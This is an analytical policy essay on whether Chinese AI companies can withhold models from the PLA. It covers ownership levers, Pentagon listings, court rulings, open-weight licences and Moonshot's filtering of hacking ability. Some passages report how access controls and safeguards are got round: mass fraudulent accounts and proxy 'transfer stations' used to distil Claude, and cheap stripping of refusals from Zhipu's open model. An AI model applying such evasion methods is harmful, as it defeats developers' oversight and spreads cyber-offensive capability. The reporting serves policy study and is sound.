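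This fits the record well, and it explains how a sincere pledge can fail without anyone breaking it. But Sun also claims that militarization is the default for every successful Chinese firm in a strategic sector, which is a lot to conclude from one company. Unitree's 364-page share prospectus never mentions the military, and Sun treats this as evidence of the system at work, but a company with no military ties wouldn't have mentioned it either.

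Unitree has not objected to the PLA's use of its robots. When the armed look-alike appeared in Moscow, Unitree's co-founder publicly disowned military use within a day or so. But the company's 2025 statement blamed third parties, and Sun reports no protest against the PLA, which had filmed itself firing the robots. New Chinese rules restricting what anyone may publish about the military had taken effect in March 2025. Austin Wang, a political scientist at RAND, told Kharon that even if Unitree knew more about the PLA's use of its robots, it could not disclose the details "without breaking the law". The Pentagon had put Unitree on its 1260H list by August 2026, when Martina asked the company for comment and received no reply.

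### The accusations against DeepSeek and Alibaba

With DeepSeek and Alibaba there is no footage to examine, only American accusations that rest largely on intelligence the public has not seen.

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters, on condition of anonymity, that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. The official said that PLA and defence-industry procurement records mentioned the company more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify the count, and DeepSeek did not respond to the allegations.

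The 150 mentions would be weak evidence that DeepSeek cooperates with the PLA, because a PLA unit can name an open-weight model in a tender without any contact with its developer. The official's more serious claim was that the support went beyond open access to the models. If so, DeepSeek has chosen to help, but the official gave no public evidence. The House committees that reported in November 2026 had months of procurement records but did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

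Alibaba faced a more serious accusation. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the PLA technical support for operations against targets in the United States. The alleged help included access to customer data such as IP addresses and payment records. The newspaper could not verify the claims. Alibaba called them "complete nonsense" and said the leak was an attempt to manipulate public opinion.

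Alibaba's denial is almost no evidence against the accusation, because the company would have said much the same thing even if it were true. A company that had helped the intelligence services would be legally bound to secrecy, and admitting it would ruin its business abroad. The memo also deserves caution, because its writers worked for a government that was competing with China over AI, and nobody outside that government has been able to test their sources.

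Alibaba's later claims in an American court carry more weight than its reply to the newspaper. A company that lies to a court risks penalties, so it has staked something in Schelling's sense, and its opponent can contest what it says. But the court claims address a different question from the reply. Even if Alibaba bans military use in its contracts and holds no military licences, as it told the court, it could still pass customer data to an intelligence agency.

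The memo's allegation also concerns a different kind of help. Handing over customer data is intelligence cooperation, which Chinese law can oblige a company to give. If the allegation is true, Alibaba cannot protect its customers' data from the state, but that shows little about whether it would agree to build AI for the PLA when it was free to decline.

### The visits to Zhipu

The newest case is Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models. The US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for aiding China's military modernization, and Zhipu said at the time that the decision had no factual basis.

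According to IANS, the two House committees reported in November 2026 that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees linked the visitors to the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, whose work they understood to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They concluded with "moderate confidence" that the unit had a channel to Zhipu, but their report does not describe any of the conversations.

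American intelligence agencies use "moderate confidence" for a judgment that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for higher confidence. If the committees meant the same, a channel is likely but unproved. The report's classified annex may hold more evidence. The committees' chairmen were also arguing for tighter limits on Chinese models, so they had a reason to publish the finding even though it was thinly supported.

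The officers may have come to buy, to ask for help with an attack tool, to warn Zhipu about its own security, or to recruit its engineers. The visitors' log would look the same whether Zhipu agreed to everything or declined. Repeated visits make a flat refusal less likely, since officers who had been clearly refused would have had less reason to return, although they might have come back to press harder.

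There is another reason to think the visitors wanted more than the published model. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself. A cyber unit would want such a model, but it could download the weights without visiting Zhipu. People from that unit who keep visiting probably want something a download does not provide, such as engineering help, unreleased models or advice on removing safeguards. A developer could still withhold these, but the public record does not show whether Zhipu did.

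### Has any firm said no?

None of the studies and investigations described here documents a Chinese AI company refusing a request from the PLA. CSET's data could not include a refusal, because award notices record only companies that bid. Kharon found a statement from Unitree that it does not sell to the military, but no sign that it had turned the military away.

The nearest case involves the drone maker DJI and other countries' armies. In April 2022, after both sides in the Ukraine war had used its drones, DJI denied selling or marketing them for military purposes and said it "unequivocally opposed" fitting them with weapons. It suspended business in both countries, according to an article that Packet Storm reposted. This was a real act of withholding because DJI gave up sales, but it was fairly safe because it did not require defying the Chinese military. Unitree likewise commented promptly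 on a robot in Moscow.

Chinese companies might have refused the PLA many times without anyone abroad learning of it. A company would gain nothing at home by announcing a refusal, and the officers would not want it known. Since March 2025, describing the PLA's request in public might also break the rules on publishing military information, so a company that wanted to win foreign customers' trust by telling them it had refused might not be able to do so legally.

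## What state ownership and Party influence add

A foreign customer who finds no record of a developer refusing the PLA may look at who owns the company instead. A private developer such as DeepSeek seems more likely to refuse than a state-owned enterprise, whose managers the state appoints. But the Chinese state can also influence a company in other ways, some of which would matter more than a shareholding to whether it refuses.

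### Ownership as a guide to control

In the law review article *Beyond Ownership*, law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng made the best-known case against distinguishing Chinese companies by ownership. They argued that large Chinese companies behave alike whether or not the state owns them, because they all need officials for subsidies and market access and all help carry out government policy. Managers of state-owned enterprises often have more freedom than the state's shareholding suggests. According to Cheng and Lim's *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2025), Milhaupt and Zheng found that only five of the founders or controllers of China's 100 largest private companies had no formal ties to the Party-state.

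A formal tie can be as slight as a seat in an advisory body, which officials give to many successful businesspeople. The figure therefore shows that business success and political standing go together, but not that officials run these companies. Businesspeople can also use these ties to influence policy. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, used a seat in the national advisory body to lobby for rules that favoured driverless cars.

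Cheng and Lim examined 15 companies that the science ministry had named "AI National Champions", including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. State equity averaged 6.17 percent, but ten had none. Two surveillance companies, Hikvision (41.6 percent) and Yitu (23.72 percent), account for about 70 percent of the sum of the 15 percentages. The zeros are for parent companies only. Tencent and Alibaba are both listed with no state equity, but a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration holds small stakes in their subsidiaries.

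The two authors conclude that the state works with private AI firms in ways that are "not necessarily autocratic". As an investor, the state usually takes a minority stake and a board seat. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, bought a stake in iFlytek, nominated a member of iFlytek's strategy committee, and agreed not to raise the stake without the controlling shareholders' consent. As a regulator, the state relies heavily on local subsidies and is sometimes lenient. Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis before China had a national law on who was liable for accidents. As a buyer, the state restricts what firms may do with government data, and many firms prefer synthetic, public or proprietary data anyway.

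So law and firms' own incentives limit the exchange between the state and AI companies. But rules that protect government data from companies don't protect those companies from the state. Cheng and Lim also say that public documents cannot capture every channel of influence, and military requests are among the least likely to appear in them. A Center for a New American Security report from June 2026, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), says the Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". That is too strong for peacetime, when the PLA advertises for suppliers and pays them, but closer to the truth for a company whose model the PLA badly wants.

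### Who owns the model developers

Cheng and Lim's list predates the rise of the start-ups that now build many of China's leading models. In August 2026 WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, traced the owners of five of these start-ups in *Built and Owned* (2026).

| Developer | Who controls it | Government stake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder, with 81.6% | 0.28%, reportedly the only outside stake with a vote |
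| Moonshot | Founder, with 51.8% | 18.1%, all through funds and partnerships |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | Founder, with 72.1% of votes at its Hong Kong listing | None given |
| StepFun | Unclear since it changed its legal form in April 2026 | Shanghai state funds invested in January 2026; size unknown |

The Zhipu figures come from its Hong Kong prospectus. WireScreen calculated the Moonshot figure by tracing each shareholder back to its own owners. If a city owns 20 percent of a fund that owns 10 percent of a developer, the city's share of the developer is 2 percent. This method measures financial stakes, not voting power, since the fund's manager votes the whole 10 percent and may never consult the city. The largest government investor in Moonshot, with 7.4 percent, is the national pension fund, which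 presumably wants a return. Moonshot's 18.1 percent may therefore be a weaker sign of state control than DeepSeek's 0.28 percent. DeepSeek's commercial investors took units without votes, and only a national AI fund got a vote. The founder can still easily outvote the fund, but a state representative with a vote also has a claim to know what the company is doing.

Founder control helps a company refuse, because no outside majority can overrule the founder. But it also means officials need to persuade only one person, who probably lives in China.

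The state's funding may give it more influence over AI developers than its voting shares do. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee wrote in November 2026 that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. Such a developer needs the state for its next funding round, regardless of who owns its shares. State investors are also becoming more important. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) reported in May that Moonshot had added a group of state-backed funds from Beijing and Shanghai as investors. DeepSeek is less exposed because its founder funded the laboratory from his own hedge fund.

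Some developers are also giving up their offshore parent companies. Most of the five began with a holding company registered abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, above the Chinese company that employs the staff and holds the licences. Under pressure from regulators, StepFun dismantled this arrangement in April 2026, and Moonshot is reportedly considering doing the same. The offshore parent gave foreign investors a company they could sue in a foreign court, but it never protected the engineers or the servers.

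### How each lever would act on a refusal

Fully state-owned firms have the least room to refuse the military. The state can replace the managers of a state-owned enterprise, and the Party chooses the heads of the largest ones. These managers can delay or do poor work, but they could not credibly promise to refuse the PLA, because the body that appoints them could withdraw the promise. A private founder can refuse without immediately losing control of the company, though the state can use its other levers to punish the refusal.

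A golden share is a small state stake, often about 1 percent, that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto over investments and senior appointments. The state introduced it for media companies in 2013 and has since extended it to internet platforms. An official could not use the veto to force a company to sell to the PLA, but could perhaps block a contract promising foreign customers that it would not. The board seat may matter more. Companies can refuse the military most easily when officials are unsure whether the refusal is deliberate, and a state director who hears the board's discussions will know whether it is.

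Party committees also bring officials closer to a company's decisions. The Party's constitution requires a Party organization in any workplace with three or more full members, and Chinese company law obliges firms to provide for its activities. The Party's Organization Department reported that 73 percent of private firms had one at the end of 2017. In a state-owned enterprise, the committee discusses and decides major matters. In a private firm, it has the narrower job of promoting Party policy and guiding the firm to obey the law. It cannot overrule the founder, but its secretary can report a refusal to supply the military, and members who took part would risk Party discipline. Many of the most important people in Chinese AI may not face that risk. WireScreen found only seven Party members among 52 leading figures in the field, mostly officials and laboratory directors, although membership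 is not always public.

Officials can pressure a developer less openly through licensing. A developer must register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the Chinese public, and a regulator can delay a new model without mentioning the military. Officials can also stop buying a company's products. A company that sells mainly to hospitals, schools and city governments could lose a large part of its revenue, while one with mostly foreign customers would lose little.

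Some state controls apply to individuals rather than companies, including limits on travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and other reports soon after said that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. Officials apparently feared leaks and arrests abroad, and none of the reports connected the limits to military work. But an engineer who cannot leave the country has a strong reason not to object to such work.

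### Punishment for something else

The best evidence of what these levers can do comes from two companies that offended civilian regulators. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and its payments affiliate Ant, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later, two days before trading was to begin, the authorities halted Ant's share sale, which would have raised at least $34 billion. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its dominant position. Ma largely withdrew from public life and later gave up control of Ant.

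Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after the Cyberspace Administration had urged it to wait. Within days the regulator opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The company left the New York exchange the following year.

Regulators had real grounds to act in both cases, since Ant arranged enormous numbers of loans while keeping very little of the risk, and Didi held sensitive data on journeys. This makes the cases more worrying for a company that might refuse the PLA, because every large technology company has done something that a regulator could punish. Officials could punish the company without mentioning its refusal, and outsiders could not prove the connection. Alibaba's fine alone was more than five times the published value of the AI contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024.

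Neither case involved the military, and both are old. Beijing has since courted private technology companies. Xi Jinping invited Ma and the founders of DeepSeek and Unitree to a meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025, and China passed a law promoting the private economy that spring. The change makes punishment less likely in an ordinary dispute, but officials still have the same powers.

Leaving China is also becoming harder. Manus, which makes an AI agent, began as a Chinese company and moved abroad before agreeing to a foreign takeover. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), a news digest, reports that on 27 April 2026 China's economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and told everyone involved to withdraw. The decision concerned the transfer of technology, but founders can also infer from it that moving their headquarters may not put them beyond Beijing's reach.

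### How the Pentagon infers military ties

The Pentagon has to decide which of these links make a company part of China's military effort. Its June 2026 update to the 1260H list added 65 entities, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, and the list now covers 188, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). A company qualifies mainly by belonging to or being affiliated with the PLA or certain state bodies, or by being a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Congress widened the contributor category in 2024.

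As DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026) explains, the June list was the first lasting version to include a reason for each company. The reasons, which appear in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), vary a great deal:

- **Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime** are "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that supervises state-owned enterprises, and affiliated with the industry ministry.
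- **Tencent** is indirectly affiliated with the PLA.
- **Unitree** has an indirect state owner and holds the title "Little Giant", which the government gives to promising smaller firms.
- **JOUAV**, the drone maker that won 12 PLA contracts, is directly affiliated with the PLA and the industry ministry, is a "Little Giant", and sits in a fusion enterprise zone.
- **Geosun** received a military production licence.

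The Pentagon gives Alibaba and Geosun the same label for very different stated reasons, a difference that a customer who reads only the label would miss. A production licence is good evidence that a company has chosen military work. An affiliation with the industry ministry shows that officials have a channel to the company, but the notice does not explain what the affiliation consists of. The Pentagon does have an argument for counting it. Besides regulating telecoms, the ministry oversees the agency that manages China's defence industry, so the channel could carry military requests, even if it never has.

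A possible channel of state influence may be reason enough to keep Pentagon money away from a supplier. *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, quotes John Moolenaar, chair of the House China committee, calling the list "a warning to American businesses" and to officials and the public. But the same standard would catch companies that nobody suspects of taking government orders. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also holds a golden share in U.S. Steel. Intel is affiliated with its government, but the shareholding alone does not show whether it could refuse the Pentagon.

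China and several of the companies rejected the June designations, as reported in The Online Citizen's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to Chinese military firms list* (2026). The companies mostly denied having military ties.

### What the courts have tested

Several companies have sued over their listings, and the cases show that the Pentagon sometimes had little evidence. In January 2021 it listed the phone maker Xiaomi under an older law, relying largely on an award that a Chinese ministry gave Xiaomi's founder and on the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. A federal judge blocked the designation that March, and the Pentagon agreed to drop it in May.

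DJI did worse in September 2025, when Judge Paul Friedman upheld its place on the Pentagon's blacklist because its drones had "substantial theoretical and actual military application" and it had received state subsidies. He rejected some of the Pentagon's claims of direct state control. But he also ruled that DJI's policies against military use were irrelevant, since the technology had both civilian and military uses, according to ChannelNews' *DJI Loses US Court Battle Over Pentagon Blacklist*.

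DJI appealed and won in part on 14 August 2026. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted that DJI knowingly received help from China's military planning apparatus. The state planning agency had recognized DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", which brings tax breaks and subsidies, and the judges thought it reasonable to infer that DJI had used them. According to a news article in the record, there were 1,636 such centres. DJI argued that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan had the same status and were not on the list, but the judges found nothing in the record to support the comparison.

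The court did side with DJI on whether it contributes to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation on that point, and the lower court had relied on the public record alone. DJI stays on the list while the lower court reconsiders, and told Xinhua it expected to "set the record straight" (闫, 2026, *DJI welcomes US court order to review its 'military company' designation*).

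Four days later Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, won on procedure in the D.C. Circuit. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) held that the Pentagon must show a company its unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. Government lawyers had argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ties by selling assets or concealing their owners. The concern is plausible, since iFlytek's executives ended up behind a PLA supplier that iFlytek had sold. But the judges saw no sign that Hesai, a publicly traded company already on the Pentagon's list, would do the same. They left the designation in place while the Pentagon reconsiders. Hesai repeated that it is an independent company making civilian products, the Chinese news site Guancha reported.

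On 7 August 2026, Judge James Boasberg temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of the drug-services company WuXi AppTec, after finding all three of its reasons for the listing factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026).

The judges considered only whether the Pentagon had followed the law and had enough evidence. WuXi's win therefore shows that the Pentagon's stated reasons were weak, but it doesn't show that the company could resist an order from Beijing.

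The DJI case matters most for a company deciding whether to refuse military work. If an American court considers a policy against military use irrelevant, and the Pentagon can list a firm for unavoidable ties to a ministry, then turning down the PLA will not keep the company off the list. Refusal also does not explain why the Pentagon removed ten entities in June. WilmerHale attributes their removal to a finding that they no longer operated in the United States.

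## Whether a developer's refusal keeps its model from the military

A company that turns down the PLA may still end up on a Pentagon list, and the PLA may still get its model. The PLA's access depends mostly on how the company distributes the model. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. A developer that does so has made its model available to everyone, including the PLA, without the PLA having to ask.

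### Models the PLA can download

The PLA asks for commercial models by name. The two House committees that reported in November 2026 cited these purchasing notices, according to IANS:

| Notice | Models named | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A model for a military office network, which staff could adapt for local use |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
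| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Help with writing software and building AI agents, on an internal network with no internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |

IANS gives no year for the last three notices, but the order of its account suggests 2026. The year is least certain for the 10 July notice. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a March 2025 notice in which a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks, with the same two capabilities as in the July notice. The July notice could concern a second range or a later stage of the same purchase.

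A military unit can run an open-weight model on an isolated network without the developer's help or knowledge, and the developer cannot recall the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, says the growing hacking ability of open models poses "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

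Purchasing notices show what the PLA wanted, which may differ from what it got. The committees identified no live operation that used DeepSeek. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and tenders but could not establish whether companies had built all the products (carried in Taipei Times, 2025). Demand seems to have broadened since then. A dozen of the 2025 tenders that Reuters saw referred to DeepSeek and only one to Qwen, whereas the May 2026 notice covered four model families. Neither set is a full count.

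Other companies do most of the work of turning these models into military tools. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Private firms won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a hardware company in Shanxi that builds mainly on Huawei chips. If DeepSeek refused all military work, 100 Trust could still deliver. The refusal would have to come from integrators like 100 Trust, and plenty of them want the work.

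If DeepSeek refused, the military would still have to do without its engineers' help. PLA experts complain that DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small drones and that a more compact version sometimes assigns targets too aggressively, according to Cheung and Lau. DeepSeek's own staff could probably fix such faults faster than a contractor could. But military-linked researchers have made progress, apparently without DeepSeek's help. Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this.

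The PLA also needs computers to run the models. In May 2025 one of its laboratories requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, whose export the United States restricts, to run "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. McFaul and Bresnick use requests like this to argue for tighter chip controls. If they are right, a foreign government that withholds chips can limit the PLA's use of an open model more than the model's developer can.

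### Licences that ban military use

Meta released the weights of its Llama models under a licence that forbade military use. In June 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on ChatBIT, a tool for intelligence work and operational decisions that they had built from an early Llama model. When Reuters reported on the paper that November, Meta replied that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorized. It could do little else, because the researchers already had the weights. Within days Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors but kept the ban on use by the PLA.

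ChatBIT was probably not an isolated case. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work. The laboratory that asked for "DeepSeek-70B" probably asked for a form of Llama too, since DeepSeek made the 70-billion-parameter model in its R1 family by further training Meta's Llama 3.3. Meta's terms should still cover that model, though the laboratory may not have known this.

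Two Chinese developers have banned military use in their model licences, then dropped the ban for later models. Zhipu's licence for its 2023 ChatGLM models prohibited military use, as did DeepSeek's licence for V3, released in December 2024. A month later DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Zhipu chose the same licence for GLM-5 in February 2026 (CNAS, *Red Lines*, 2026). The most likely reason is commercial, because businesses prefer short, familiar licences, so the change is weak evidence that either company wanted the PLA as a customer. But a PLA unit can now run R1 without breaching DeepSeek's terms.

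Alibaba has released most of its open Qwen models under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence with no military ban, and OpenAI chose the same licence for the open-weight models it published in August 2025. Alibaba told the American court that its contracts prohibit military use. That may be true for its paying customers, but a PLA unit that downloads Qwen accepts no such term. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, but the conditions target large commercial users and exempt internal use, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A PLA unit that ran Kimi on its own network for its own purposes would very probably be exempt.

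Even a clear ban is hard to enforce against an army. The developer first has to discover the breach, and Meta had a published paper as evidence only because the researchers wanted academic credit. A Chinese developer would then have to sue the PLA in courts that do not constrain the state. Meta would face the immunity that foreign governments have in American courts. That immunity has an exception for commercial activity, but it would still make the case slow and uncertain.

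A lawsuit in US courts could not force the Pentagon to stop running the model either, because a federal statute limits copyright owners to claims for money when the government infringes. Courts have also not settled whether copyright protects model weights. A ban is more likely to influence a private integrator that does business abroad and could be sued there.

### Models that stay on the developer's servers

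A developer that keeps its weights private has much more control, because it can monitor requests and cut off users it suspects. Anthropic, for example, says it does not offer Claude commercially in China or to companies that Beijing controls, and that it monitors for violations.

A developer's refusal does not keep determined military users from its models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) draws on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents to show how military-linked researchers use American models. They rely on distillation, which trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. At the North University of China, the weapons-linked institution that bought Unitree's robots, researchers used a Claude model to write training data for a tool that classifies social media posts. According to the copy of the article on MyJoyOnline,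 researchers at PLA Unit 96941, which does intelligence and cyber work, thought outside models unsuitable for classified material. They instead had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks.

In both cases the developer's access rules failed to keep the researchers out but limited what they could take. The researchers got the model's text output but not its weights, and a model distilled from that output picks up only some of the original's abilities. They also could not safely build a secret system around a foreign service that might close their account.

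Chinese companies have done the same on a far larger scale. According to Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, few enough for many of them to pass as ordinary customers. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI described how requests arrive through cloud providers, through services that bundle many models and hide details about the user, and through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". When a developer blocks one route, software switches to another.

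A PLA unit could buy access from the same proxies, but it may not need to. A Chinese developer that trains a model on Claude's answers and publishes the weights passes some of Claude's ability to anyone who downloads them. Moonshot denies that it built Kimi K3 by distillation.

Ordinary sales also weaken a developer's control. If a developer sells through a cloud provider, the provider knows the customers better than the developer does. An integrator can hide the final user completely. Landship Information Technology, for example, fits AI systems to military vehicles, including those of the state arms maker Norinco. If a company like that licensed a closed model for "vehicle software", the developer would see only a commercial customer. The licence could forbid military resale, but the developer would have to audit the customer to detect a breach.

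A developer gives up the most control when it installs its model on the customer's site, as customers with strict security rules often require. The customer then has a working copy, and the developer can no longer see the requests and can only refuse updates and support. Anthropic was in a similar position at the Pentagon, where it could not see what officials asked Claude to do.

A developer that runs its model on its own machines and vets its customers can keep out most military users in peacetime, though some may get in by hiding who they are. In China, this would work only until mobilization, when officials could take over the machines.

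### Leaving a capability out

A developer can also withhold a capability from every user, so it does not have to identify the military ones. Moonshot took a similar approach in October 2026, when it announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the company removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and simulated practice tasks but tried to preserve its general programming skill.

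Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering with its own test, which requires a model to find and exploit flaws in software. K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent, and a version without the filtering scored 90.5 percent. K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

For the published model, this kind of withholding requires no trust in what Moonshot does later. An official could order a company to reopen a closed account or ignore its usage policy, but Moonshot would have to train the model again to add an ability it never learned.

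However, the filtering removed only about a sixth of the new model's improvement. The model gained 48 points over its predecessor and would have gained 57.5 without the filtering. A PLA cyber unit that replaced the old Kimi with the new one would still get a much better hacking tool, and it could train the missing material back in using exploits it already holds. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee, anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model for a few thousand dollars of computing. Teaching a model a missing skill should cost more than removing its refusals, but the difference is smaller if the model already programs well.

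Moonshot may also still have the unfiltered version, since it needed one for the comparison. Officials could ask for it while the public got the weaker one, and outsiders would again have to trust Moonshot not to hand it over. Beijing's policy is compatible with such a split. Shortly before the release, China proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malware and restricting the export of tools that find software flaws automatically, InternetUA reported. These rules would keep such abilities from foreigners without affecting the PLA.

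Filtering also works only for abilities that civilian customers don't need. Besides cyberattacks, the PLA's notices asked for help with office work, software and medical records, and no company could remove those skills and still sell its model.

### When another supplier accepts

A cyber unit that found the filtered Kimi too weak could use Zhipu's GLM instead. The House committees reported that the US standards agency NIST had identified Zhipu's newest release as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

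The Pentagon also had alternatives when Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. It had signed agreements as large as Anthropic's with Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, and that December it put Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. xAI reportedly agreed to "all lawful use" on classified systems a few days before Anthropic's deadline, and OpenAI announced its own classified agreement late on 27 February 2026, hours after President Trump's ban. Replacing Claude may have taken much longer than signing these agreements. The Pentagon allowed itself six months for the changeover, which suggests that it expected some difficulty.

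Anthropic's refusal may have improved the terms its rivals got. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and within days, after public criticism, it added more explicit wording on surveillance. Critics doubted that the wording restricted the Pentagon any more than existing law did.

How much one refusal achieves depends on how many other companies could supply the military instead. CNAS counts seven Chinese developers with formidable models. If each independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing the PLA, the chance that all seven would refuse would be 0.5⁷, or less than 1 percent. Even if each had a 90 percent chance of refusing, it would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent, so the PLA would still be slightly more likely than not to find a supplier. In reality the decisions would not be independent, because a shared professional norm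 could lead all the companies to refuse and pressure from Beijing could lead them all to accept.

If the company with the best model refuses to supply a military, the military loses that model's advantage over the next best one it can get, for as long as the advantage lasts. The British institute has estimated that open models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten in early 2025, according to The Decoder. The House committees' account of Zhipu's model fits that estimate. The American developer that reported on the model in September 2026 judged it about as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. On these figures, if every leading closed developer refused to supply an army, the army would have to use open models, which would put it about half a year behind. That could matter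 a great deal in a cyber conflict, where the side with the newer model may find flaws before the other side can fix them.

The Pentagon can also fall back on open models. The US military and defence contractors have shown significant interest in OpenAI's open-weight models, according to a WIRED article summarized alongside CSET's *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026). If OpenAI stopped working with the Pentagon, the military could keep running any copies it had already downloaded.

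## Whether outsiders can check that AI is being withheld

The PLA can download a model even if its developer has refused to work with the military, and a developer can help the PLA without leaving a public record, so a foreign customer learns little from a company's promise. Governments could make the promise instead. If Washington and Beijing agreed on limits for military AI and let each other check compliance, a customer would no longer have to guess whether Alibaba could defy an order, because the limits would bind the government that gives the orders.

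Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at an American national laboratory, use the history of nuclear weapons to argue for such limits in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, yet they gave up whole classes of missiles because both were safer without them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state that holds back alone may fall behind a rival that doesn't, so it will hold back only if it can see the rival doing the same. Between states, the threat of retaliation replaces the courts that enforce a company's promises.

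A treaty would remove the problem that a government can override its own firms. Whether anyone could verify it depends on what exactly the state promised, because "withholding AI from the military" can mean three things:

- The firm does not serve the military. It signs no contracts, gives no engineering help and closes military accounts. The evidence is in the firm's books, its customer records and its engineers' time.
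- The military does not run the firm's model. The evidence is on the military's own computers.
- The military does not use AI for a banned purpose, such as choosing targets without human approval. The evidence is in what soldiers and machines do, whichever company made the model.

An auditor could confirm that DeepSeek had never served the PLA on the same day that a PLA laboratory was running DeepSeek's published weights.

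### When military and civilian uses look alike

States have managed to control some technologies that have civilian uses but not others. To explain why, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves in modern times by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. States need closer inspection to catch cheating when distinguishability is low, but inspection is dangerous when integration is high because inspectors will see many things besides the one they came to check.

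| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships between the world wars: limits that spies could check |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

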